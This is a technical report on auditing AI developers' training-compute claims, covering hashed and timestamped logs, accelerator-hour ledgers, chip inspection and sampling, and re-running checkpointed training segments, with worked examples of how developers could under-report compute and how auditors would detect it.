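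A developer could also write all eight entries in June for a run that ended in March, then hash them and lodge the root the same day. Every check would pass, but the timestamp would prove only that the entries existed in June. The delay between an event and the lodging of its hash therefore matters as much as the hash. Lodging a root every hour for 54 days produces 1,296 hashes, or about 41 kilobytes. With hourly lodging, a developer that wanted to lie would have to invent its entries during the run, before it knew how the run would turn out.

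Someone who steals a developer's signing key can sign false entries and backdate them, and a dishonest developer can claim a theft to disown a genuine entry. Outside timestamps help in both cases because they show which entries existed before the theft. If the developer only loses its key, it can't sign new entries, but anyone can still check the old ones with the matching public key. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a signature may fail to verify after it expires, even though the signed item is still valid. This is likely over ten years, so the developer should keep the certificates and timestamps with the records.

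Hash functions also weaken with age. MD5 dates from the early 1990s, and by 2004 researchers could produce two different files with the same MD5 hash. They did the same for SHA-1 in 2017, about two decades after its release. A developer writes its own records, so it could prepare two files with the same hash, lodge the hash and decide later which file to show. This is easier to hide in a container image than in a plain-text log, because the matching files contain stretches of meaningless data. These attacks don't let anyone forge a match for an existing file that somebody else wrote.

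SHA-256 has no known weakness of this kind, but records made today may have to last until 2036 or later. If SHA-256 starts to look weak, the developer can hash the records and their old timestamps again with a newer function, and lodge the new hash before anyone breaks SHA-256. A retention rule would need to require this, because developers could easily forget to do it for a model that has left the market.

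### Designs for logging AI development

The audit trail by Ojewale and colleagues is one of the easier designs to adopt. A developer adds a few lines to a training program that uses the Hugging Face software library. The program then logs the start and end of fine-tuning, each pass through the data, each saved checkpoint, and settings such as the batch size. Staff can add approvals and exceptions to the same chain.

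Like their minimum record for pre-training, this log omits GPU-hours. The trail can show only the order in which somebody wrote the entries, although they claim it verifies the order in which the events occurred.

The design lets companies share evidence without sharing raw logs. A company publishes a signed reference to a log entry and a few harmless details, such as a hash of the model file. The developer of an open model could do this for its token log. A company that modified the model would then know the log existed, and an investigator could later request the log and check it against the reference.

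*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) describes FG-Trac, a system that stores the final hash where the developer can't change it. FG-Trac groups training logs into a Merkle tree and puts only the final hash, called the root, on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers copy. The paper claims that any later change to a log is immediately exposed, but someone still has to recalculate the root and compare it with the public one. The public record is the same size for each batch of logs, but the developer also has to keep private records that grow with every event.

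*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes a way to price training data, includes a ledger that links the training documents to the finished model. An auditor makes four checks:

1. Recalculate the Merkle root from the list of document IDs.
2. Replay the hash chain from the model's initial weights to the last entry.
3. Compare the hashes of the initial and final weights with the expected starting weights and the claimed model.
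4. Check that the recorded evaluation results agree with the ledger.

The ledger's final fingerprint includes the number of entries, so an auditor who holds a copy of the fingerprint would notice if the log had been shortened. But the Merkle root covers only document IDs, so a developer could replace the text behind an ID without changing the root, unless the ID is itself a hash of the text.

Large files such as checkpoints need faster hashing. At 1 GB per second, a computer could hash 1.2 TB of telemetry in 20 minutes, but a 65 TB checkpoint would take 18 hours. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a fine-tuning audit system that splits the data into chunks, hashes them in parallel on the accelerators and then hashes the list of hashes.

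Other designs seal a record of each piece of work. NovaFabric seals a complete AI agent session, with an RFC 3161 timestamp and a separate Merkle log for each customer. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) describes a design for fields such as clinical trials. It links the records of operations in a chain or tree, and every record is the same size, which makes storage needs easy to predict.

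*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking deep learning experiments, points out that a system can't require developers to fix the whole training procedure in advance, because they often search for the right settings as they go. In a run like Llama 3, where the settings changed during training, a hash of the first day's settings file would show that nobody had altered the file, but the file would not describe most of the training. The log needs a new hashed entry every time somebody changes a setting.

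## Showing that nothing has been left out

A set of records is complete if no relevant job, machine or period is missing from it. Hashes can't establish this, because they protect only what somebody has logged. Suppose a developer logs 40 jobs, hashes the entries into a Merkle tree and files the root with a regulator. If an engineer started a 41st job by logging in to the servers directly, without using the scheduler, there is no entry for it to hash, and every proof will still check out.

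Under-reporting compute mostly means leaving jobs out. A developer that wants a smaller total can change an entry or omit one. A changed entry may conflict with a token log, a checkpoint or an old hash, but an omitted job has no entry to check, and its token log and checkpoints are probably missing too. Honest mistakes are often omissions as well, for example when a team forgets that another office did some of the fine-tuning.

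Slurm numbers its jobs in sequence, so a gap in the numbers may mean that an entry was deleted. A job that ran outside Slurm leaves no gap, so an investigator has to start from the machines instead of the log to find it.

### A ledger of accelerator-hours

In compute accounting, the auditor lists every accelerator the developer controls and multiplies their number by the hours in the period. The developer must then assign every accelerator-hour to a job, idle time or repair. Any hours left over could have gone to an undeclared job. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses the same logic to rule out a forbidden training run by showing that too little compute is left over for one.

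Suppose a developer owns 10,000 H100 GPUs and an auditor examines 90 days, or 2,160 hours.

| Entry | GPU-hours | Supporting record |
|---|---|---|
| Job 1, pre-training | 6,000,000 | Scheduler entries and token log |
| Job 2, answering customers | 6,480,000 | Server logs |
| Jobs 3 to 40 | 4,320,000 | Scheduler entries |
| Idle | 2,400,000 | Power readings |
| Repair | 900,000 | Fault logs and repair tickets |
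| Unassigned | 1,500,000 | None |
| Total | 21,600,000 | List of chips |

At 40 percent of the chips' 16-bit peak, pre-training comes to 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The unassigned hours are only 7 percent of the total, but at the same utilisation they could account for another 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If the 41st job fine-tuned the same model, the true total is 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer should have notified the Commission.

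The ledger can show that nothing has been left out only if its list of chips is complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes undeclared use of known data centres from the existence of hidden ones, and a ledger addresses only undeclared use. To check the list of chips, an auditor needs purchase invoices, delivery notes and a count of serial numbers in the racks. For Llama 3, Meta would have had to account for the 8,000 GPUs in its cluster that pre-training never used.

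### Reconciling the ledger with the bills

If the developer rented the 10,000 chips, the cloud company's invoice should show 21.6 million GPU-hours, including idle hours, and closely match the developer's records. Even if the company rounded up to whole hours and billed each of the 1,250 servers for one extra hour, the difference would be only 10,000 GPU-hours, or 0.05 percent, so a missing 1.5 million hours would be obvious.

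The developer could make the ledger match the invoice by labelling the missing job as idle time. An auditor can check for this using the power bill. If a working H100 draws 600 watts on average and an idle one draws 100, the false label would leave an average of 500 watts per GPU unexplained for the length of the job.

| | Working | Idle | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| False ledger | 16.8 million GPU-hours | 3.9 million GPU-hours | 10.5 GWh |
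| What happened | 18.3 million GPU-hours | 2.4 million GPU-hours | 11.2 GWh |

The gap is about 7 percent. It disappears if the auditor's estimate of the average working draw is 45 watts too low, which could easily happen when the chips do several kinds of work. A bill for the whole site would be even less precise. The comparison would therefore probably not reveal this hidden job, though it would reveal a much larger one.

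Meters on each server would work better. Eight chips listed as idle should draw about 800 watts together, so a reading of 4,800 watts on that server's meter would stand out.

### Hidden work inside declared jobs

A developer could also pad a declared job, for example by recording 6 million GPU-hours for a run that needed 5 million. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to check for this.

The auditor calculates how many GPU-hours an efficient developer would have needed for the operations in the declared run. If the example's pre-training could have run at 50 percent of peak instead of 40, it would have needed only 4.8 million GPU-hours. The other 1.2 million would count as unexplained, even if the developer was honest but inefficient. Baker and colleagues suggest using a rate that developers achieve in practice, and helping inefficient developers reach it.

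The auditor uses the chips' power consumption to estimate how many operations they performed, and limits how far this can exceed the number the model required. The limit has to leave room for recomputation. If it allows a third more operations, as in Beam's reinforcement learning, a developer that doesn't recompute could hide 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP behind the example's pre-training.

The auditor counts only the hours in which power draw or network traffic matched the pattern expected for the declared job. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might fit a job into fewer hours while imitating its usual pattern.

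Estimating operations from power draw is especially unreliable when a developer is trying to cheat. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy that an Nvidia A100 uses per operation. It varied with the number format, and even within 16-bit arithmetic it varied by about a factor of two, mostly because of the values being multiplied. A developer can therefore do its declared work with less energy and use what it saves for hidden work.

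In the worst case, the upper limit on hidden work exceeded the chip's full capacity in its declared format, because the hidden work could use faster 8-bit arithmetic. Re-running the declared work and imposing other restrictions lowered the limit to about 6 percent of capacity. At the same share, 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP could still be hidden on the 10,000 H100s, which is twice the size of the missing job. These limits are deliberately pessimistic, and the measurements come from single chips in a laboratory.

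### Shavit's proposal

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a 2022 language model, proposes a way to find undeclared runs without relying on the developer's ledger. The design has three parts, and much of the later work on compute accounting builds on it.

1. **On the chip.** At random moments, the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. It stores a hash of this snapshot where only the firmware can write, or sends it to a server the inspectors trust. The timing has to be random, or the developer could swap in fake weights just before each snapshot.
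2. **At the data centre.** For every run, the developer keeps a transcript containing the settings, the training data in order and intermediate checkpoints. It gives the inspectors hashes of the transcript and must match each snapshot to a declared run. The inspectors check the match by re-running parts of the training.
3. **In the supply chain.** Governments keep a directory of who owns each chip, starting at the factory. Shavit thought this was practical because fewer than two dozen plants could make such chips in 2023.

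Inspectors then choose chips at random from the directory. They check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. If a chip took part in an undeclared run, its snapshot won't match any transcript. The developer can't easily invent a matching transcript, because a set of weights is nearly unique to the data and settings that produced it.

A developer could declare one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights that inspectors can regenerate. This rule would need an exception for ordinary fine-tuning, which starts from trained weights. The developer would also have to keep transcripts of small runs, because a snapshot alone doesn't show the size of the run it came from.

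### How many chips to inspect

Shavit's sampling argument depends on large runs needing many chips. Suppose a forbidden run needs H operations and lasts T days, and each chip can do *a* operations per day. The run then needs at least H/(aT) chips. If the developer owns C chips, the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part is at least H/(aTC).

The chip must also have saved a snapshot. With an average of f snapshots a day and inspections every M days, the chance that it saved at least one is 1 − e^(−fM). Multiplying the two gives q, the chance that one inspection finds evidence:

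q = H/(aTC) · (1 − e^(−fM))

The chance that *n* inspections all miss is (1 − q)^n. To catch the run with probability p, the inspectors need:

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

Shavit assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days, monthly inspections, a run lasting a year and a 90 percent chance of detection. For the example's 10,000 H100s and a run of 10^25 FLOP, the numbers are:

- The run needs at least 317 chips, or 3.2 percent of the total.
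- A chip has a 95 percent chance of saving a snapshot in a month, so q is 3.0 percent.
- The inspectors need to check about 75 chips a year, or six a month.

Real runs don't reach peak speed, so they need more chips and are easier to detect. Stretching a run over more time uses fewer chips, but inspectors make more visits during the run, and in Shavit's calculations the chance of detection falls by less than 5 percent. Using more chips for less time makes detection more likely.

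A snapshot from the first H operations of a run doesn't prove that the run continued past H, so the calculation applies only to runs of at least 2H. To catch a run of 10^25 operations, the inspectors have to set H at 5 × 10^24, which doubles the number of inspections to about 150 a year.

The number of inspections needed also grows in proportion to the number of chips. Shavit estimated that catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world would take 232,000 inspections a year, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

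He lists three running costs for the developer and the inspectors: the time chips lose while saving snapshots and checkpoints, storage for the transcripts, and computing power for checking them. He doesn't estimate the total, and says only that developers would accept an extra 1 percent on their compute spending much more readily than 20 percent. Storage could be a large part of the total because the transcripts include checkpoints.

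Even if Shavit's scheme worked, its guarantee would cover only the chips that the developer lets inspectors monitor, so an auditor would still need a ledger for the rest. Hundreds of thousands of chips already sold in 2023 lacked the necessary security features, and some chips would need exemptions because firmware can't reliably tell AI training from work such as climate modelling.

### What reviewers consider feasible

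*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table shows the ones that would help complete a ledger.

| Mechanism | Contribution to the ledger | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | Each customer's hours at one provider | Deployable now |
| Physical inspection | Count of chips | Deployable now |
| Power monitoring | Rough check on idle time | Deployable now for coarse detection |
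| Software that classifies workloads | Separates training from other work | Deployable now if the operator cooperates |
| Chip registry | List of each owner's chips | Near-term |
| Meters on the chip | Count of operations | Needs research and development |
| Proof of training, including Shavit's design | Matches chips' snapshots to declared runs | Needs research and development |

An auditor could build a ledger now, but would have to rely on the operator's cooperation to know what the chips were doing. The main hardware still missing is a meter that the chip's owner can't alter. H100s already count operations, but Ansari considers these counters weak against a dishonest owner, because they are accessible through firmware and Nvidia designed them for debugging. He cites an estimate that secure mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to reach enough chips.

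*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more optimistic and rates compute accounting as moderately feasible within a year. The method would re-run samples of the work and classify the rest, which doesn't require new chips. But Ansari found no systematic tests of workload classifiers against operators who disguise their jobs. One set of classifiers recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but the data came from a cluster whose users had no reason to hide anything.

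*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that a verifier work from outside the chips, hashing and timestamping all the data that enters and leaves a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs account for that traffic. The proposal doesn't cover data centres that the verifier doesn't know about.

Baker and colleagues expect that operators will be able to get around both on-chip and off-chip checks until research makes substantial progress. They consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews the closest to ready, though they don't know how well these would work. Large AI projects involve hundreds of people, and an engineer could notice that a job they worked on is missing from the ledger.

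### Rented chips

When a developer rents chips, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that the cloud company check the customer's jobs against the hours it billed. But each company can check only its own billed hours. If a developer rents from four cloud companies and lists three, its ledger can match all three invoices and still omit the hours it rented from the fourth.

The proposal would deal with this by having cloud companies share information. Without such a system, an auditor could look for the fourth company in the developer's payments, which accountants already check for other reasons. But a payment made by a partner or a subsidiary might not appear there.

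### Training and inference on the same chips

Inference, which means answering customers' requests, is the hardest entry in the example to verify. Demand rises and falls, so a developer could train on the same servers at night and record all the hours as inference.

An auditor could use the server logs to calculate how many operations the answers required, but the hours those operations took depend on utilisation. Baker and colleagues say utilisation can vary from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work and the hardware. Suppose the logged operations amount to 10 percent of what the chips could have done at peak over the 6.48 million hours. If the auditor thinks 15 percent was achievable, the same answers needed only 4.32 million hours. This modest disagreement about efficiency leaves 2.16 million hours unexplained, enough for 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP of training, which is more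 than the missing job used.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a detector that learns what declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. When a chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI, the alarm was on 99.8 percent of the time, while a classifier trained to recognise AI training raised no alarm. However, if the recording the detector learns from already contains hidden training, the detector accepts that training as normal. An auditor can expose this problem by running a test training job and seeing whether the alarm goes off.

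The simplest solution is for a developer to reserve separate servers for inference and log every time it moves one to training. This leaves far fewer server-hours for the auditor to question.

The ledger also has to separate customer requests from the generation of private training data, because generating that data counts towards the EU's cumulative total. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that current thresholds attach no duties to inference itself, so regulators have had little reason to develop records for it.

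### Runs divided among companies

A model's total training compute can be undercounted even when every company's ledger is complete. Suppose three companies train the same model one after another, passing on the weights, and each uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Each ledger balances and shows a run below the threshold, but the model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total, which is above it.

Ansari compares dividing a training run into smaller jobs to splitting a bank deposit to avoid a reporting limit. He cites an analysis in which a developer could divide the 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP used to train the language model BLOOM into 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. Dividing a run also no longer requires fast connections between sites. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes.

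The auditor needs to know which weights each job started from. The ledger should also record where the resulting weights went, so that the auditor can ask for the next company's ledger. Shavit instead proposes treating all owners as one and sampling from all the world's chips, which takes many more inspections.

### Trade secrets and small users

Companies have good reasons to object to a full ledger. A competitor who saw it could learn how many chips a developer has, when its next model is likely to finish training and how much customers use its products. Ansari also cites warnings that intrusive monitoring could threaten civil liberties and concentrate power.

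Several proposals would limit what auditors see. Under Shavit's system, the developer first hands over only hashes of its transcripts. The checks then run on a cluster that both sides trust and that is isolated from the outside world, so auditors learn only whether a run passed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would produce receipts for their work. A developer could combine these receipts to prove that none of the work belonged to a run above a compute threshold.

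These designs protect the weights, data and code better than they protect the ledger. An auditor must see the hours to add them up, and the hours show how large each job was. A developer could let the auditor read the ledger only on its premises, as Illinois law allows for audits in that state, and file a hash of the ledger with the regulator so that later investigators can check that it hasn't changed.

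Checking inference may require the prompts customers sent, so their data needs separate protection. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping prompts for only a few days, keeping a random sample, or letting large customers store their own. They estimate that storage would add about 0.01 percent or less to the cost of processing the data, so privacy is a better reason than cost to limit storage.

Small users could be exempt. Baker and colleagues would monitor only the use of thousands of chips over several months, and Shavit excludes consumer devices. Someone who rents a few GPUs wouldn't need to keep a ledger, because the cloud company already records the hours.

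Any exemption also leaves a gap in the records, so its size matters. At 40 percent utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, or 3,250 chips for 90 days. If the law exempted anyone with fewer than 100 chips, at least 33 exempt owners would have to cooperate to hide such a run in that time. Fewer owners could hide it if they took longer, so an exemption should limit chip-hours over a year or more as well as the number of chips.

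## Re-running parts of a training run from saved checkpoints and data

Re-execution tests a developer's token log against the model itself. An auditor re-runs a stretch of training from a saved checkpoint and compares the result with the next checkpoint the developer saved. This test is useful because the log could describe training that never happened, even if the developer hashed it every hour and balanced its ledger.

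### What a re-run involves and what it proves

A segment is the stretch of training between two saved checkpoints, here A and B. The auditor checks a segment as follows:

1. Check the hashes of both checkpoints, the data and the settings against the ones the developer lodged earlier.
2. Load checkpoint A, including the optimizer's state and the state of the random number generators.
3. Feed in the recorded batches in the recorded order, for the recorded number of steps.
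4. Compare the resulting weights with checkpoint B.

At the speed Meta reported for Llama 3 405B, an hour-long segment has about 600 steps and 9.6 billion tokens.

If the weights match, the auditor knows that running this computation on this data turns checkpoint A into checkpoint B, which is strong evidence for the number of steps and tokens in the segment. During the re-run, the auditor can also use the chips' counters to measure the operations per step, without relying on the developer's utilisation figure.

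A match doesn't rule out other computation, so the auditor still needs the ledger. The developer may have reached checkpoint A through training it never declared, repeated the segment after a crash, or used other chips to generate the training text.

The checkpoints also have to form an unbroken chain. Each segment must start from the final weights of the previous one, and the last must end at the released model. The initial weights must come from a random seed that the auditor can use to regenerate them, or from an earlier model with its own records. *SciCheck* states that its protocol doesn't yet require such a chain, so a developer could submit segments from one run and the model from another. Auditors can check the chain using only the hashes, which takes almost no compute.

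### How the idea developed

Berghoff (2020), working at Germany's federal office for information security, described an early version of this method in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*. It was meant to expose attackers who slip harmful examples into training data. The protocol puts the network's design, the settings, the random seeds, a hash of every data item, the order of the data and the weights into a signed hash tree. An auditor can then repeat the whole run or only some segments. Berghoff assumed that the same records always produce the same weights, but ensuring this turned out to be the main difficulty.

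Berghoff also identified the kind of cheating that matters most for a compute audit, in which a developer logs an ordinary number of steps for a segment that contained many more. Only re-running that segment would prove it. He suggests checking segments more often if the weights changed unusually much, but warns that a cheater could alter neighbouring checkpoints to smooth out the change.

Submitting a hash of each checkpoint every hour would limit this trick, because a segment couldn't contain more steps than the cluster can do in an hour. Meta's chips ran at 41 percent of their peak, so they could do at most about 2.4 times the usual number of steps in an hour. To hide an extra 14 percent of compute, the developer would have to falsify at least 10 percent of the segments, unless it also used chips outside the declared cluster.

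Jia, Yaghini and colleagues designed a similar log in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), for settling ownership disputes and checking work done on hired computers. The log contains the initial weights, the batches used and the weights at intervals, and the verifier recomputes whichever steps it chooses. Keeping the log doesn't change the training. They argue that the log is secure because working backwards from the final weights to a convincing history takes at least as much computation as training.

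Re-running parts of a training run protects against a thief who claims work he never did. A developer that understates its compute is instead hiding work it did, and it has the resources to do more. Later researchers also showed that early schemes of this kind could accept forged transcripts.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a stricter standard, under which the check must withstand a cheater with any feasible amount of compute. The developer hands over a transcript containing the data, settings and checkpoints. The transcript must be faithful, meaning that the training it describes leads from each checkpoint to the next. It must also be unique, meaning that the developer can't find a second valid history for the same weights. The developer has to fix the random seed and data order in advance, which makes a second history harder to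 find.

Repeating every run in full would be too expensive. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that did this would spend as much on compute as all AI developers combined. They suggest re-running a few suspicious segments and checking the rest with a test that uses less compute.

The test that needs less compute relies on a model temporarily doing unusually well on text it has just trained on. The auditor takes a small sample of each segment's data and checks whether the model's advantage on it jumps at the expected checkpoint. Choi and colleagues saw this effect in GPT-2 and in the Pythia models, where it was clearer at 1 billion parameters than at 70 million. Their methods can add as little as 1.3 percent to the compute of the original run.

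The test can estimate how much of the declared data the developer skipped. This estimate is less useful for a compute audit, where the more likely problem is training on more data than declared. Choi and colleagues call their methods an initial proposal and don't claim to have proved them secure.

### Why honest re-runs can differ

Two honest runs of the same training steps can give different weights because computers round after every addition, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them from left to right, each small number is rounded away and the answer is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, the answer is 1.01.

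GPUs split large sums into pieces and add them in parallel. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, explain that different GPU types have different numbers of computing units and different memory delays, so they add in different orders. In their tests, repeating a run on the same GPU type gave identical results, but repeating it on another type gave results that diverged, even with the same software version, the same random seed and settings that force repeatable arithmetic.

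Recent attempts to reproduce training runs on a single type of GPU have had mixed results. *Training and Inference Dynamics of PLDR-LLMs* (2026) reports that replaying two 2,048-step runs from their seeds reproduced the final weights and optimizer state bit for bit. One replay used a different GPU of the same type. But in *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), the loss of seeded reruns differed by up to about 0.02, and the differences could decide whether training stalled. Both papers used small models, so their results are weak evidence about a run on thousands of GPUs.

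An auditor can allow for these differences or remove them. Choi and colleagues allow for them by measuring how far the re-run ends from checkpoint B, as a share of the distance the weights moved during the segment. An error of 0.02 means the re-run ended 2 percent of that distance from checkpoint B. The auditor accepts errors up to a limit, which has to be above ordinary hardware noise and below any error a cheater could use.

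Srivastava and colleagues describe a way to remove the tiny differences between results computed on different GPUs. The developer trains in a more precise number format than the model needs and rounds the result of each layer. Rounding usually erases the differences, but not if the two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If one GPU gets 0.2349999 and another gets 0.2350001, rounding to two decimal places gives 0.23 and 0.24. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

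With this method, Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights on three types of Nvidia GPU for an image model with 23 million parameters and for GPT-2 with 117 million. Their prototype increased training time by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 for the auditor.

Exact results also help settle disputes. If the developer and the auditor each hold a hash tree of the checkpoints, they can find the first checkpoint on which they disagree by repeatedly halving the range. With 1,296 hourly checkpoints, this takes at most 11 comparisons, and a judge then needs to re-run only one hour of training.

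The rounding log would be very hard to use for a frontier model. For GPT-2, it took about 20 MB per step after compression, less than a hundredth of the space needed to save the weights at every step. But each step processed only 512 tokens, so the log took about 40 KB per token. At that rate, a log for Llama 3's 15.6 trillion training tokens would take about 600 petabytes (PB; 1 PB is a thousand terabytes), and a larger model has more layer outputs to log for each token. Srivastava and colleagues leave training across many machines to future work.

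A cryptographic proof of correct training would make re-running unnecessary, but such proofs are still far too slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that takes 22 minutes to prove one training step of a 10-million-parameter network on 16 images.

### How many segments to check

If a share f of the segments is false and the auditor checks k segments at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

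1 − (1 − f)^k

With 10 percent of the segments false, 30 checks find one 96 percent of the time. The table gives the chance for other cases.

| Segments checked | 1 percent false | 10 percent false | 30 percent false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 percent | 65 percent | 97 percent |
| 30 | 26 percent | 96 percent | Over 99.9 percent |
| 100 | 63 percent | Over 99.9 percent | Over 99.9 percent |
| 300 | 95 percent | Over 99.9 percent | Over 99.9 percent |

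Checking 30 segments works about as well in a run of 10,000 segments as in a run of 1,000, so the auditor has to re-run a smaller share of the training as runs get longer. The method is weak at catching cheating that affects only a few segments. In one of Berghoff's examples, a cheater alters 5 of 2,500 segments, and an auditor who checks 50 misses the cheating 90 percent of the time.

Re-running thirty one-hour segments of a 54-day run repeats 2.3 percent of it. On Meta's 16,384 GPUs, that would still take about 490,000 GPU-hours. An auditor with 1,024 GPUs of the same type and efficiency would need 20 days. Spreading the model over fewer GPUs also changes the order in which numbers are added, so the auditor would have to accept small differences in the results or use software that prevents them.

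**When to choose the segments.** The auditor must choose which segments to re-run only after the developer has lodged the checkpoint hashes. A developer that knew the choice in advance could train those segments honestly and fabricate the records for the rest. Once the hashes are lodged, the developer can't replace a checkpoint, because the new one wouldn't match its hash. SciCheck proposes choosing the segments with a source of randomness that doesn't exist until the hashes are lodged, such as the next entry in a public ledger.

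Choosing which segments to re-run while training is still under way can help the developer predict later checks. For example, if the developer knows there will be exactly ten checks and all ten happen by the halfway point, it can falsify the second half without risk. SciCheck suggests giving every segment the same independent chance of selection, so that earlier choices reveal nothing about later ones. *Trusting What You Cannot See* recommends waiting until training is over where possible, because even the timing of checks can reveal which parts the auditor prefers.

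### Two recent systems

AFTUNE (the fine-tuning audit system in *Trusting What You Cannot See*) and SciCheck both combine lodged hashes with random re-runs. AFTUNE is for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model whose weights they can't see. SciCheck is for scientists who want to check each other's results.

| | AFTUNE | SciCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 14 billion parameters | About 500,000 parameters |
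| What the auditor re-runs | A few layers, for 4 to 16 steps on language models | The whole model, for 50 steps |
| Where it runs | A protected area of a processor at the cloud company | The auditor's own machine |
| Cost of recording | 11 to 36 percent more training time on the two language models | No figure for extra training time |

The protected area is a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that shields code and data from the machine's owner. The auditor learns whether the check passed without seeing the weights. Such areas have little memory, so AFTUNE divides the model into blocks of layers and saves the numbers passed between them. The saved data grows with every token. An auditor with enough GPUs to load the whole model could do without these numbers and keep only checkpoints.

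AFTUNE calculates its detection rates from the sampling formula and the number of blocks each kind of cheating would affect. If the cloud company skips a quarter of the steps and the customer re-runs 5 percent of the blocks, the chance of detection is 87 percent. If the company changes a tenth of the parameters during a single step, re-running half the blocks finds the change only half the time. AFTUNE gives no measured rate of false alarms, but argues that they are unlikely because, in its tests, rounding differences in the weights were far smaller than the changes any useful tampering would make.

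*SciCheck* measures errors by comparing 2,700 small training runs, some honest and some falsified. With ten segments per run, it caught every falsified run in which half of the steps were invented. It missed 2 to 4 percent of runs with 30 percent of steps invented, and 31 to 47 percent of runs with 10 percent invented. The formula predicts about 35 percent for the last case.

SciCheck wrongly rejected 4.4 percent of the honest runs of its image classifier and none of those of the other two networks. The classifier's arithmetic isn't exactly repeatable on a GPU, so the system had to allow larger errors. In one case, the limit was loose enough that it accepted a segment in which only 35 of the 50 steps were real. The re-runs took less than two seconds per submission, but the complete check required 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining because the auditor also trained a reference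 model.

AFTUNE and SciCheck were tested on models much smaller than frontier models. DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model is more than 100 times as large as the largest model in AFTUNE's tests and about 3 million times as large as the one in SciCheck's. AFTUNE's overhead fell as the models grew, but even an 11 percent slowdown would add about a week to Llama 3 405B's 67-day training run.

Neither paper tests the case where a developer trains for longer than it declares. Re-execution should detect this in any segment it covers, because re-running the declared steps would not reproduce checkpoint B.

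### What the checkpoints take up

A checkpoint stored in 32-bit format takes up 12 bytes per parameter, 4 for the weight and 8 for the two running averages that a typical optimizer keeps. The checkpoint needs to include these averages because the optimizer uses them to compute the next step.

405 × 10^9 × 12 bytes ≈ 4.9 TB

Saving this every hour for 54 days gives 1,296 checkpoints, or 6.3 PB. If each checkpoint were 65 TB, the maximum under Meta's figures, the total would be about 84 PB, so an auditor's copy should leave out anything that re-execution doesn't need.

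Storage was a much smaller problem when Berghoff wrote. He considered networks of about 134 million parameters large and estimated that each checkpoint would take up at most 2 GB. Llama 3 405B has about 3,000 times as many parameters.

AFTUNE can save only some of its checkpoints and recompute each missing one from the saved checkpoint before it. With one checkpoint a day, a 54-day run of this size would store 54 checkpoints, or about 0.26 PB. But to check a random hour, the auditor must first re-run the training between the previous saved checkpoint and that hour, which takes 11.5 hours on average. The recomputed checkpoint must also match the original bit for bit, or their hashes will differ.

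In SciCheck, the developer submits one hash covering all the checkpoints from an epoch (a full pass through the data). The auditor then chooses segments at random, and the developer deletes the rest. This cut peak storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in the tests. Large language models don't usually train in epochs, but the developer could submit a hash for each day of training instead. With hourly checkpoints, the developer would hold up to 24 at a time, plus two for each chosen segment.

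| Method for a 54-day run | Most storage needed | Re-run time for 30 random hours |
|---|---|---|
| Save hourly, keep everything | 6.3 PB | 30 hours |
| Save every 6 hours | 1.0 PB | About 105 hours |
| Save daily | 0.26 PB | About 375 hours |
| Save hourly, choose daily, delete the rest | About 0.4 PB | 30 hours |

The last method is the best of these for a routine audit, but it has a serious drawback if doubts arise late. An investigator three years later can re-run the chosen segments but can't choose new ones. If a former employee says that something odd happened in the third week, the checkpoints from that week may be gone. Keeping a daily checkpoint as well would add about 0.26 PB and allow a slower check of any day.

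The developer can use a random number from a public source to choose which segments to keep each day, so no auditor has to be present. An investigator can later confirm that the developer kept the segments chosen this way.

### Which data to keep

The auditor needs the tokens exactly as the chips received them. The original documents aren't enough, because filtering, splitting and shuffling affect what goes into each batch, and the software for these steps changes. The sizes below are for Llama 3's 15.6 trillion tokens, assuming 4 bytes per token and an average of 1,000 tokens per document.

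| Record | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the documents at each step | About 0.1 TB | Shows which data went into each batch |
| Hash of each document | About 0.5 TB | Shows that data supplied later is the original |
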